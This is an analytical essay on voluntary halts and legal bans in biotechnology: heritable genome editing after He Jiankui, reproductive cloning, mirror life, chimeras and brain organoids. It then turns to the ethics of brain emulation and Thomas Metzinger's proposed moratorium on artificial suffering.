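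### The 2015 summit's conditions

In 2012 scientists adapted CRISPR to cut DNA at a chosen place, which made genome editing cheap enough for an ordinary laboratory. In October 2015 UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee, an advisory group of 36 experts, said that doctors should alter the genome only to prevent, diagnose or treat disease, and only if descendants would not inherit the change (UN News, 2015). Genethique's *Unesco's International Bioethics Committee calls for a moratorium on DNA editing techniques* described this as a call for a moratorium.

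That December the American, British and Chinese academies of science held a summit in Washington. The organisers concluded that it would be "irresponsible to proceed" with any pregnancy from an edited embryo until researchers had resolved questions of safety and effectiveness and there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate. They also wanted a regulator to oversee any such use. They said laboratory research on edited embryos could continue.

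The organisers named nobody to decide when the conditions were met. The Berg letter of 1974 had also asked for voluntary restraint, but it called for a meeting within months at which scientists would decide what to do next. After 2015 a scientist who wanted to go ahead could decide alone that the work was safe and the public approved. The message also became less clear in February 2017, when a committee of the American academies wrote that trials might be permissible for serious diseases, under strict oversight. Critics noticed that the committee no longer required a societal consensus first.

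### How He Jiankui evaded review

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls from embryos that his team had edited. The team had tried to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that HIV usually needs to enter cells. The medical case was weak. The girls' father had HIV, but clinics could already prevent a father from infecting his child by treating him and washing his sperm. The edits also failed to reproduce the natural mutation that protects some people from HIV. A third edited child was born to another couple in the trial in 2019.

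Chinese health ministry rules from 2003 prohibited clinics from altering the genes of embryos meant for pregnancy, but breaking them was not in itself a crime. He Jiankui had an ethics approval in the name of a private hospital in Shenzhen. The hospital said its committee had never met to discuss the project and the signatures were probably forged. In January 2019 provincial investigators agreed that the approval was a forgery. They also found that other men had given blood samples in place of the fathers, because the fathers had HIV and the rules barred them from fertility treatment. According to the court that later tried the case, doctors implanted the embryos without knowing they had been edited.

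Several scientists at American universities, including a Nobel laureate, had heard about the plan or the pregnancy. Some objected privately, but none made what they knew public. They had no international body to report to and no rules for handling information shared in confidence.

He Jiankui's secret came out largely because he wanted recognition. He had hired a publicist, recorded videos, and entered the trial in a public registry that November. A journalist found the entry shortly before the planned announcement. An edited child looks like any other, so a clinic that wanted only the parents' money might have gone unnoticed.

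In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan for practising medicine illegally. China later made it a specific crime to implant edited or cloned human embryos, according to BioEdge's *New Chinese law bans alteration of human genome*.

### The dispute over the word "moratorium"

He Jiankui presented the work at a second summit, in Hong Kong. The organisers condemned it but said it was time to define a "rigorous, responsible translational pathway" towards trials. In March 2019 eighteen scientists and ethicists from seven countries responded in *Nature* by calling for a global moratorium. They included Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang, two CRISPR pioneers, and Paul Berg, who had led the call to pause gene splicing 45 years earlier.

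"Adopt a moratorium on heritable genome editing", published in Nature in 2019, proposed that governments voluntarily commit to allowing no pregnancies from edited embryos for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could allow a particular use if it gave about two years' public notice, discussed the plan with other countries, and established that its own society broadly supported it. Laboratory research could continue as long as nobody implanted the embryos.

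Several prominent scientists agreed that nobody should use edited embryos to start a pregnancy yet, but rejected the word "moratorium". David Baltimore, who had chaired both summits, said the organisers had avoided the word because it suggested fixed rules in a field that needed to adapt to new discoveries. Jennifer Doudna, a CRISPR pioneer, preferred strict regulation and did not sign the call for a moratorium. Others argued that another declaration would not have stopped He Jiankui, because he had broken existing rules.

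Baltimore's objection applies more to the word "moratorium" than to the plan, which had an end date and let each country make its own decision afterwards. The point about He Jiankui is stronger, because a person who forges an ethics approval will probably ignore a moratorium too. But most violations need accomplices and bystanders who stay silent. If governments had adopted a moratorium, the American scientists who knew of He's plans would at least have known that this was a violation and not a colleague's bold experiment.

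An ordinary regulator can be enough to stop a scientist who wants to stay within the law. In 2019 Denis Rebrikov, a Russian biologist, told *Nature* of plans to implant edited embryos. Russia's health ministry said this would be premature. Rebrikov promised to wait for permission, and there is no sign that he broke the promise.

In September 2020 an international commission set up by the American academies and Britain's Royal Society reported that nobody could yet edit embryos reliably enough to attempt a pregnancy. It recommended that, if that changed, the first uses should be for serious diseases caused by a single gene, in couples who had little or no chance of producing an unaffected embryo. Such couples are rare. When both parents carry one copy of a faulty recessive gene, for example, about three-quarters of their embryos will be free of the disease, and a clinic can identify those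 embryos by testing. The commission also recommended an international channel for reporting suspected violations, which might have helped the scientists who knew about the Shenzhen pregnancy.

### Start-ups and criminal law

In May 2025 the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy, the American Society of Gene & Cell Therapy and the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, which represent gene-therapy researchers and companies, called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable genome editing. Their members mostly make edits that patients do not pass on to their children, so the halt would barely affect their work. It might also protect them from a public backlash if somebody else's edited baby were born ill. The advice may still be good, but a promise of restraint is worth much more from people who would otherwise do the work.

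Those people were founding companies, and within months two American start-ups, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, had announced plans to develop embryo editing. A third, Bootstrap Bio, had similar aims. Preventive raised about $30 million and said it would not attempt a pregnancy unless its research showed that editing was safe. Since December 2015, Congress has used budget laws to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering any trial that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, so a company would have to run one abroad. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Preventive had looked into working in the United Arab Emirates. American stem-cell research similarly moved to private and foreign funders after 2001.

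Most countries that have considered heritable genome editing forbid it. According to the Genetic Literacy Project's *100+ countries have outlined legal restrictions on editing human embryos* (2021), 75 countries prohibit it, five of them with exceptions, and none explicitly permits it. But dozens of countries have no clear rule, and a company could go ahead by operating in just one of them.

A government can also disapprove of the work for years without making it a crime. Japan was considering a ban on implanting edited embryos in April 2017, according to The Japan News' *New policy to ban pregnancies with genetically modified embryos* (2017). It first relied on guidelines that did not cover doctors at private hospitals and whose only sanction was "naming and shaming", according to S&T Office Tokyo's *Japan allows gene editing for research only*. The Science Council of Japan warned that nobody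 could have punished the editing itself if the 2018 births had happened in Japan. In 2019, a government panel called for discussion of a law, but another panel did not approve the outline of a ban until December 2025, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Eyes Ban on Gene-Edited Babies*.

The Japanese parliament passed the law on 17 July 2026. It bans implanting a genome-edited embryo in a human or an animal, and violators face up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to 10 million yen, or both. Jiji Press' *Japan Enacts Bill to Regulate Gene-Edited "Designer Babies"* reports that the law also covers embryos from eggs and sperm grown from stem cells. Basic research remains legal, but researchers must send their plans to the government and wait 60 days before starting. The government can order changes or stop the project.

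Implantation is a good place to draw the legal line because it is a single act by an identifiable doctor. American officials, by contrast, have struggled to define dangerous virus research by what it might produce. The penalties should also deter private clinics, which the old guidelines did not cover, but they will do less to stop a couple from travelling abroad. The Science Council of Japan argued that rules in one country are insufficient when people can move so freely.

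### Why nobody seems to have cloned a person

Reproductive cloning would create a child with nearly the same genes as an existing person. Many countries have banned it since the birth of Dolly the sheep became public in 1997, and there is no confirmed case of anyone breaking those bans. A company linked to a religious sect announced a cloned baby in December 2002 but never produced any evidence. One can't rule out a clone whose parents have kept quiet, but in nearly thirty years there has been no known cloning equivalent of He Jiankui's gene-edited babies.

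The law explains only part of this. Governments tried to negotiate a United Nations treaty against human cloning but failed because some insisted on also banning the cloning of embryos for research. In 2005 the General Assembly instead adopted a non-binding declaration by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. The United States still has no federal statute against cloning a person, only state laws and the FDA's claim of authority over any attempt. If bans were the main restraint, we would expect someone to have taken advantage of the gaps between them.

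Low demand explains more. Most people who can't conceive can turn to IVF or donated eggs and sperm, and few would prefer a child who is a genetic copy of one parent. But some demand exists. Companies charge around $50,000 to clone a pet dog, so grief can lead people to pay for cloning, and several people who wanted to clone humans in the early 2000s claimed to have volunteers.

Technical difficulty is probably the best explanation for why no one is known to have cloned a person. The team that made Dolly started with 277 reconstructed eggs and got one lamb. Nobody cloned a monkey by the same method until a team in Shanghai announced two in 2018, after putting 79 embryos made from fetal cells into 21 surrogate mothers. With cells from adult monkeys, which would be the usual aim in people, the team used 181 embryos and 42 surrogates, and the only two babies born died soon afterward. A doctor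 with similar results in people would need dozens of women to donate eggs or carry pregnancies, most of which would fail. It would be hard to recruit that many people secretly, or to keep them quiet after so many losses. By contrast, He Jiankui enrolled eight couples in his embryo-editing experiment, and the women could use their own eggs and carry their own children.

Difficulty, low demand and the law also reinforce each other. A law that threatens a doctor's licence works better when the procedure needs a large medical staff and few people are offering to pay for it. If cloning became as easy as embryo editing, preventing it would depend more on the bans, and their success so far would be poor evidence that they would be enough.

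### The warning about mirror life

The halt on mirror life has been observed even more fully than the one on heritable genome editing, because nobody can make mirror life yet. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a pair of hands. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed ones, and a mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein et al., 2026) estimates that scientists might be able to create one in 10 to 30 years.

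The danger comes from how poorly mirror molecules fit with ordinary ones. Immune systems identify many microbes by the shape of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might infect people, animals and plants without triggering their usual defences. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might be unable to attack it. If it also found enough to eat, it could spread like an invasive species. Even if doctors could treat some patients, it would be impossible to treat all the wild plants and animals at risk.

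Few biologists thought about this in February 2019, when about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest exciting projects to the US National Science Foundation. In *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026), the synthetic biologist John Glass recalls that nobody there specialised in immunology or infectious disease, and that everybody thought mirror bacteria were "cool". According to *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026), the foundation awarded $4 million that year to a group that hoped to build mirror cells, and Chinese and European public funders supported related work.

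The discussion changed when Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who studies the risks of biotechnology, began to suspect that mirror organisms could cause unstoppable infections. In February 2022 he put the case to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping to hear that he had missed something. Relman consulted ecologists and immunologists with the same hope, but none could dismiss the idea. Timothy Hand, an immunologist at the University of Pittsburgh, was unworried at first because mammals can make antibodies against almost any shape. He changed his mind after considering that immune cells have to detect an invader before the body makes antibodies.

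In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in *Science*, *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life*, with a 299-page technical report. They included Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota who had shared the 2019 grant. The group recommended that nobody create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence showed that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They asked funders to refuse projects with that goal, and wanted nobody to make certain key components, such as a complete mirror genome. They asked for no new restrictions on making mirror molecules for drugs and research.

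Adamala and colleagues also rejected the compromise that had ended the gene-splicing moratorium, which was to use weakened bacteria. They argue that no safeguard would let the work resume, because a weakened mirror bacterium could still escape its limits through evolution or human error, and once it existed, somebody could deliberately remove its weaknesses.

Scientists rarely ask for a ban in their own field. In The Scientist's *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, signatories described themselves as "passionate defenders" of free research but considered mirror bacteria an exception. Several had wanted to build the bacteria themselves, which makes their call for a ban more persuasive than the gene-therapy bodies' request to halt work that their members weren't doing.

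### Who has agreed to hold off

By 2025, members of the group knew of no scientist still trying to create mirror bacteria, according to Think Global Health. Several American funders, including the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, have said they will not pay for such work, and the July 2026 US policy on dangerous pathogen research bars federal money for it. Britain's main public research funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse.

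UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a precautionary global moratorium. In February 2026 the World Health Organization published *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life*, which describes catastrophic harm as plausible and the foreseeable benefits as few. On 9 March the UN Scientific Advisory Board, which advises the secretary-general, published *Mirror Life*. It warns that falling costs could enable more people to try to make a mirror organism, and calls for a global forum to agree on red lines well before anyone can make one. An American and a Chinese arms-control organisation have also jointly declared that such organisms "should never be created" (GCBR Organization Updates, 2026).

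None of these statements is binding on laboratories. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, told Ireland he was disappointed that the major scientific bodies had not declared even a narrow moratorium on work that would lead directly to mirror life.

At a panel in Geneva in June 2026, a participant asked how the rest of the world could hold accountable the few countries able to do this research. The panellists cited the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out chemicals destroying the ozone layer, as an agreement that lasted because its members benefited (GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026)). That treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and manufacturers could develop substitutes. Mirror life has a comparable substitute, since chemists can already make mirror molecules for medicine without bacteria,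 but there is no equivalent of the trade restrictions.

### How strong the evidence is

David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, thinks the warning exaggerates the danger. In BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, he points to animal studies in which short mirror proteins provoked strong immune responses, and argues that several common antibiotics should work on mirror bacteria because the drugs do not depend on handedness. Other critics note that glycans, the sugar chains on cell surfaces, already vary in handedness among natural microbes, and that immune systems cope with both kinds. Andy Ellington, a biotechnologist at the University of Texas at Austin, told Ornes that mirror life was "about position 382" on a list of threats to humanity.

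Some of these points can be tested by experiment. Adamala and colleagues cite studies in which mirror proteins did not reliably trigger antibodies, so results differ from one molecule to another. Computer simulations by Fady and a colleague suggest that few existing antibiotics would work against mirror bacteria. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience is offering grants to test antibiotics and immune responses in the laboratory using mirror molecules, without building a mirror bacterium. Even if antibiotics did work, that would mainly ease concerns about human patients and do little to ease concerns about crops or wildlife.

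The National Academies held a workshop on the subject in Washington in September 2025. Participants listed basic unknowns, including whether a mirror organism could compete for food in nature and whether any predator could eat it. One speaker said significant evidence for assessing the threat was lacking, and another wanted a research programme to narrow the disagreement among experts. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) records these as individual views, not a consensus.

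The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit that grew out of the December 2024 warning, requested the workshop. Its supporters include Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which had also paid for Esvelt's early research on the risk. The GESDA panel discussed whether such funders have too much influence over which dangers get attention. That is a fair question, but one could ask the same of the public agencies that paid for mirror biology before anyone had studied its risks, and sceptics had plenty of opportunity to speak at the workshop.

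Laboratory tests on molecules may never satisfy the condition in the 2024 warning. Nobody can be sure how a complete mirror bacterium would behave without making one, which is what the signatories want to prevent. The halt they propose could easily become permanent, and they would probably accept that because they see so little to gain from the organism.

### How far upstream to draw the line

The most contentious question is which earlier steps to stop. Ting Zhu of Westlake University in Hangzhou leads one of the main laboratories making mirror molecules. In a September article in *Nature*, Zhu (2025) agreed that scientists should not create dangerous organisms of either handedness, but argued that limits on basic research were premature.

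Zhu first argues that mirror life is very far off. Zhu's laboratory took nearly four years to make one mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids, and a bacterium needs hundreds to thousands of different components. The laboratory has been trying since 2016 to make a simplified mirror ribosome, the structure that assembles proteins, and expects to need several more years. Nobody can yet build even an ordinary self-replicating cell from its parts.

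The other argument is that the research could lead to new drugs. The body breaks down mirror molecules slowly and tends to react to them mildly, so drug developers are already testing dozens of them. A mirror ribosome could make drug candidates much faster than chemists can. Zhu therefore proposes that governments wait to write rules until somebody assembles an ordinary self-replicating cell from biological parts. They would still have time then, because a mirror cell would be much harder to build.

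People who agree about almost everything else disagree about whether scientists should make a mirror ribosome. Adamala would stop before that step, because she thinks the path from a mirror ribosome to a living mirror cell would be fairly straightforward. Zhu sees a large gap between the two. Fady would rather nobody made a mirror ribosome, but could accept it if scientists never put it into a cell.

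| Where to stop | Who supports it | What it would cost |
|---|---|---|
| At the complete organism | Nearly everyone in the debate | Very little, because chemists can make the useful molecules |
| At a mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins | Adamala and colleagues | Little at present, since nobody is close |
| At a mirror ribosome | Adamala and some other scientists | A possible faster way to make drugs |
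| Review once an ordinary synthetic cell exists | Zhu | Nothing until then, but less time to act afterwards |

An advantage of Zhu's checkpoint is that everybody would notice when somebody reached it. Its weakness is that the two fields are advancing at the same time. If Zhu's laboratory or another had already made a good mirror ribosome when the first synthetic cell appeared, several of the barriers meant to allow time for rule-making would be gone. The checkpoint would be safer if it applied to whichever came first, the ribosome or the cell.

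Sebastian Oehm, who signed the 2024 warning and co-founded a company that works on mirror proteins, told BBC Science Focus that a line should not be drawn just before the final bad outcome, because even a small violation would then put the world at risk. This is a good reason to stop before making a mirror organism, but it doesn't establish which earlier step is the right place to stop. The same argument could be made against each step in turn until all mirror chemistry was off limits, which Oehm doesn't want.

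Both sides have a stake in the outcome. Restrictions on mirror ribosomes would directly limit Zhu's research, and Zhu declared competing interests in the *Nature* article. In *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation*, Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman (2025) warn that some scientists may want to protect their own lines of research, and recommend also consulting people outside the field. But the scientists who work with the molecules know best how hard the next step is, so leaving them out would be a mistake.

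### What makes people comply

The three technologies differ in ways that affect how well a halt is likely to hold.

| | Heritable editing | Reproductive cloning | Mirror life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could do it | Many fertility clinics, with help from a gene-editing specialist | A few expert teams with many egg donors and surrogates | Nobody yet |
| Who wants it | Some couples with inherited disease, parents who want enhancements, and investors | Very few people | A few curious scientists, most of whom have changed their minds |
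| Would anyone notice a violation? | Perhaps not, if the parents and clinic kept quiet | Probably, because so many women would be involved | Perhaps from unusual purchases, but possibly only after an escape |
| When the main calls for a halt came | Three years after CRISPR | Right after Dolly, before anyone could clone a person | At least a decade before anyone could do it |
| Confirmed violations | Three children | None | None |

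A halt on heritable editing is the hardest to enforce on almost every row of the table. The required skills are common, violations are easy to hide, and some customers want the procedure for sympathetic reasons. Criminal law can still deter much of it, because the work needs a licensed clinic and few doctors would risk prison for one patient. But most countries with good fertility clinics would need such laws, and a reporting channel would help in those without them.

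Mirror life is easier to control at present because creating it would be so expensive. Cuéllar and colleagues estimate that a determined effort costing $500 million to $1 billion might produce mirror bacteria in less than ten years. Few organisations could spend that much, and most scientists would depend on a large funder. If all the large funders refused, most projects would lack the money to proceed, but Cuéllar and colleagues point out that researchers could turn to any funder that did not refuse. Adamala and colleagues also suggest monitoring purchases of the chemical building blocks of mirror DNA, which could reveal a project early enough to stop it.

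A government that wanted a mirror-life weapon could fund the work and make the supplies itself. The weapon would also threaten the country that released it, which ought to deter a rational government, but that is a weak safeguard. A single violation could also do far more harm with mirror life than with embryo editing. Editing the embryos that became three children was a serious wrong to two families, but the rest of the world can carry on as before. The escape of one mirror bacterium might be irreversible, so a halt that holds 99% of the time could be a success for embryo editing and still end in disaster for mirror life.

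### Acting early on a guess

Cuéllar and colleagues argue that the best time to stop mirror life is now, because the risks are severe and acting now would sacrifice little. They compare mirror life with nuclear weapons, which governments began trying to control only after the United States had used them. Adam Day of the United Nations University said in Geneva that regulators often take a technology seriously only once markets depend on it. Embryo editing supports this view. In 2015 a halt faced almost no commercial opposition, but ten years later several companies had investors who would lose money if it lasted.

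The objection is that people who act this early know very little. The blog post *Mirror Life* (2025) describes an argument to this effect by the biotechnology writer Alexander Titus. He argues that imagined disasters have repeatedly led to calls for moratoria, on gene splicing, modified crops and synthetic cells, and that the benefits arrived but the disasters did not. Zhu similarly compares early limits to banning alternating current long before cities had electricity.

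These are examples of technologies that turned out well, so they can't show how often early warnings are wrong. Public health experts warned against leaded petrol in the 1920s, and companies sold it for decades before governments accepted that the experts were right. The social scientist David Collingridge described the general difficulty in 1980. While a technology is new, people can easily change its course but can't foresee its effects. By the time they understand the effects, its course is hard to change.

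An early guess about danger doesn't have to be very reliable if we lose little by acting on it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a line of work has a 1% chance of causing a harm of 100, and that a three-year halt has an even chance of revealing whether it would. If the work is worth 20 in total and loses 1 for each year of delay, the halt has an expected gain of 0.4 and a loss of about 3, so it is a bad idea. If the work is worth only 2 and loses 0.1 a year, the gain is 0.49 and the loss about 0.3, so the halt is worthwhile even though the guess about the danger is just as shaky.

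A halt on mirror bacteria resembles the second case, since even their former enthusiasts can name few benefits that chemistry could not provide. A ban on mirror ribosomes is closer to the first, because it might delay useful drugs and a ribosome is not dangerous by itself. Current evidence therefore supports a firm halt on making mirror bacteria or complete mirror genomes. For mirror ribosomes, it supports an agreed review before anyone makes an efficient one, while immunologists study the danger further.

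Somebody would have to call that review. Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe, a policy research institute, told Ireland that many people involved feel it is too early to act. She wanted them to agree on which signs would show that it was time to act and who should watch for those signs.

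## Applying the steps to brain emulation and possibly conscious software

Nobody has yet made a mirror bacterium or software that everyone agrees can feel pain. But biologists can already put human cells into animal embryos and grow human brain tissue in a dish. Either technique might produce something that can suffer, and no test would settle whether it does, so biologists have already faced a version of the problem that software raises.

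### Chimeras and brain organoids

A human-animal chimera is an animal that carries some human cells. In September 2015 the NIH stopped funding experiments that put human stem cells into very early animal embryos, where the cells can end up in any organ, including the brain. Some of the scientists hoped to grow human organs in pigs for transplant. The NIH wanted time to consider the ethics, including whether human cells might change an animal's mental abilities.

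In August 2016 the NIH proposed to replace this funding bar with committee review of the most sensitive projects. The proposal drew about 22,000 comments, but the NIH had still not adopted it by 2021, when the National Academies reviewed the field. That April, an international team reported putting human stem cells into 132 monkey embryos in China, three of which were still alive 19 days after fertilisation.

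The bar's scope also fitted the worry badly. It covered early embryos, so it did not apply when Stanford scientists transplanted human brain tissue into newborn rats in 2022. The tissue grew to fill about a third of one side of the brain.

The Stanford transplants were neural organoids, which imitate part of a developing brain. Expert bodies chose not to halt research on organoids. The National Academies concluded in 2021 that organoids were extremely unlikely to be conscious or feel pain in the foreseeable future, and that existing oversight was adequate for the time being. Organoids were a few millimetres across and far simpler than a brain, and they let scientists study human brain disorders that animals do not get. The Academies advised revisiting the question as organoids became more complex. In Britain, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics discussed in a 2024 briefing how oversight could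 keep up with the science, and did not ask researchers to stop.

Halting research on tissue that almost nobody thought could suffer would have been hard to justify. But unlike the 14-day limit on embryos, "revisit it later" doesn't specify when. Each new organoid will be only slightly more complex than the last, so there will be no obvious point for a review unless somebody names a size, structure or pattern of activity that triggers it.

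### What researchers can emulate in late 2026

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes an emulation from a simulation. A simulation only has to match a brain's outputs, whereas an emulation has to match them by reproducing the brain's internal causes at some chosen level of detail. A chatbot trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer well, but it would probably invent an answer if asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits.

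The fruit fly is the most advanced case among animals with legs. In September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced the finished map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord. Stuart Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2025) had described the map in a preprint, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*. Such a map, called a connectome, records which neurons connect to which, and through how many synapses.

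A month later, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, reported how much behaviour follows from the wiring alone. They turned a female fly's connectome into a network of 172,433 simple model neurons, kept the settings of an earlier brain model, and connected the network to a simulated body. Twenty simulated flies searched nine arenas for 32 odour sources and reached 95% of them. They reached 18% when the team shuffled which neurons connected to which, and 2% when it replayed the original leg commands with the senses switched off. The flies could also learn to avoid an odour that had attracted them.

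This is strong evidence that the wiring matters, but the model is far from a complete fly. Outside the body, only seven of fifteen known pathways passed all the team's tests. A fixed rule converted the activity of leg neurons into steps. The team had to reduce one class of synapse to 15% of its original strength to get a realistic response to odours and learning specific to one odour.

Lifelike movement alone is weak evidence that a model reproduces an animal's brain. Tuthill and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, connected a worm's connectome to a fly's body and trained an artificial network to translate between them. The result walked much like a real fly, even though worms have no legs. Lifelike movement also misled viewers in March 2026, who thought a video from the company Eon Systems showed an uploaded fly. The company's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026)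 explained that separately trained controllers did the walking and that the model largely lacked learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that a real test would compare activity inside the model with activity inside a living fly.

Emulating a mammal's brain is much further off. Scientists have mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse brain in detail, but the whole brain has about 500 times that volume, according to the BRAIN Initiative's *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience*. In the largest piece of human brain mapped in similar detail, scientists had fully checked only 104 neurons when Zanichelli and colleagues wrote. No one has recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once, so there is no complete record of activity to check an emulation against.

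### What remains open

The main question is whether an emulation could suffer, which is a question about moral status, like the one about embryos. Many philosophers think that a mind depends on how its parts affect one another, not on what they are made of. On that view, an accurate enough emulation of a mouse in pain would be in pain. Others think that consciousness depends on living tissue or on the physical structure of the machine. According to integrated information theory, a prominent theory that emphasizes physical structure, an ordinary digital computer would not be conscious even if it ran a perfect emulation. Both sides expect the emulation to behave exactly like the mouse, so watching it will not show who is right.

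Consent is a separate problem. Mapping a brain in the detail needed for emulation destroys it, so a human donor would have to consent in advance and be scanned after death. American rules on research with human subjects protect living individuals, so they don't cover a dead donor or, presumably, the software. A donor can give away tissue, but it is less clear that a donor can consent on behalf of the mind that results. If the emulation is a new person, it never consented. If it is the same person as the donor, it should be able to withdraw, as any research subject can, but it could do so only if the people running the computer let it.

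Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine a company in 2080 that builds an emulation called Emma from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers, so even the donor's identity is unclear. At first Emma's processing is incoherent. After the equivalent of several million years of trial and error, it resembles dreaming or psychosis, and Emma thinks clearly only after another million or so. To make sure she is safe, the company then confines her, watches her and modifies her goals. Bradley and Saad argue that people would consider many of these steps serious wrongs if done to a human being. They conclude that developers should delay creating such systems until someone finds an ethical way to make them safe, which they don't claim is impossible.

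Deletion and copying are harder to judge, because our moral rules assume that each person has one body and one life. Pausing an emulation and restarting it a year later might be no worse than anaesthesia. Deleting the only copy looks more like killing. If a laboratory runs two identical copies for an hour and then deletes one, perhaps somebody has died, or perhaps somebody has lost an hour of memories. People also disagree about whether two identical copies in pain involve twice as much suffering as one, and a laboratory that runs thousands of copies can't avoid taking a position.

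### Metzinger's moratorium

In *Artificial Suffering* (2021), the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger called for a global moratorium until 2050 on "synthetic phenomenology", meaning conscious experience in artificial systems. It would ban research that aims to create such experience, and research that knowingly risks creating it. The argument runs as follows:

1. Nobody should risk adding to the total amount of suffering without very good reasons, especially if the increase could be huge and irrevocable.
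2. Conscious machines could bring about such an increase. They might one day outnumber people, and they might suffer in ways we can't recognise.
3. We have no good theory of consciousness, and no theory of suffering that applies to machines as well as animals, so nobody can calculate the risk.
4. It is unethical to run an incalculable risk of this size.
5. Research that aims at machine consciousness or knowingly risks it should therefore stop until we understand much more.

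Metzinger calls the feared outcome an "explosion of negative phenomenology". Negative phenomenology is any experience that a system would avoid if it could. He thinks one such explosion already happened when evolution produced animals with nervous systems. He also assumes that preventing suffering matters more than increasing happiness.

The moratorium comes with a research programme that could shorten, extend or narrow it. As a start, Metzinger proposes four conditions that a system must meet to suffer. It must be conscious, have a conscious model of itself, be able to represent something as bad for it, and be unable to recognise that its self-model is only a model, so that it experiences the bad state as its own. If engineers could reliably block any one of these conditions, the system could not suffer, and regulators could allow it. For example, a machine might consciously register damage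 without feeling that the damage was happening to *it*.

This is a better plan for ending a halt than most of the biological moratoria had, because it includes a date and a research agenda. But no institution has to carry out the research or decide whether it has succeeded, and the same was true after the 2015 summit on genome editing. A more basic problem, which Metzinger acknowledges, is that research on artificial suffering might be the first thing to cause it. If so, the halt would forbid the experiments that could allow it to be lifted.

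The fourth premise is the most contestable. It is a version of the strong precautionary principle, so it faces Sunstein's objection that stopping the research would also cause incalculable harm. Giving priority to suffering doesn't answer this objection, because people and animals are already suffering from diseases that the research might help to cure.

The ban also depends on what researchers believe. A company that thinks its models might be conscious would be knowingly taking the risk, while one that sincerely dismisses the idea would not, so the companies that take the question most seriously would face the strictest limits. American rules on dangerous pathogens have a similar defect, because they rely on scientists to recognise their own work as dangerous.

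### The category-error objection

In *Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology*, Krzanowski (2024) argues that Metzinger makes a category error, like saying that the number two is blue. We know from experience that people suffer, but Metzinger, on this reading, assumes that conscious machines would have the same mental capacities as people, including the ability to suffer, and then treats these imaginary machines as a fact that requires action. Krzanowski accepts the argument as speculation and as a general warning about uncontrolled AI, but not as grounds for a ban.

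This objection partly misreads Metzinger, who writes that machine suffering might be very unlike ours and describes conscious machines that could not suffer at all. It would also rule out acting early on mirror bacteria, which are imaginary too, yet biologists had good reason to act before anyone made one. An argument about risk needs only a realistic possibility. The two sides dispute whether machine suffering is one, so calling it a category error assumes the answer to that dispute.

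Krzanowski's call for evidence is more convincing. Metzinger offers no estimate of how likely machine suffering is, and a ban lasting almost thirty years needs more support than the fact that nobody can rule such suffering out. In open reviews of an earlier draft, Jonathan Edwards agreed that Metzinger's case was muddled but found Krzanowski's argument insufficient without more detail about where the false assumptions lay. John Draper agreed that AI would not suffer as living things do and saw no need for a ban on that basis, but suggested considering software based on a whole-brain upload separately.

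The distinction between chatbots and emulations seems right. A chatbot's resemblance to us might be superficial, because its designers did not copy anything that suffers, whereas an emulation of a mouse would copy the organisation of an animal that can feel pain. Someone could still deny that the emulation feels anything, but they would need a theory on which feeling depends on the biological material.

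Metzinger's emphasis has since changed. In *Applied ethics* (2025), he still treats machine consciousness as a risk that calls for caution, but names "social hallucinations", widespread false beliefs that a system is conscious, as possibly the most immediate danger. One suggested remedy, much easier than stopping a field of research, is to stop language models from calling themselves "I".

### Sandberg's alternative, and an emulated mouse in pain

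In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) proposes that researchers carry on without settling the question by assuming that an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original and treating it accordingly. An emulated mouse would then get the same protection as a living one.

Suppose a laboratory wants to test a painkiller on an emulated mouse with a damaged nerve. Under this principle, the researchers would take the plan to an animal ethics committee. The committee would ask whether they could learn the same thing without causing pain, whether they had planned the fewest possible tests, and when they would stop each one. The researchers would have to relieve the pain as soon as the measurement was over. With software they could relieve it instantly, by stopping the run or silencing the simulated neurons that transmit pain signals.

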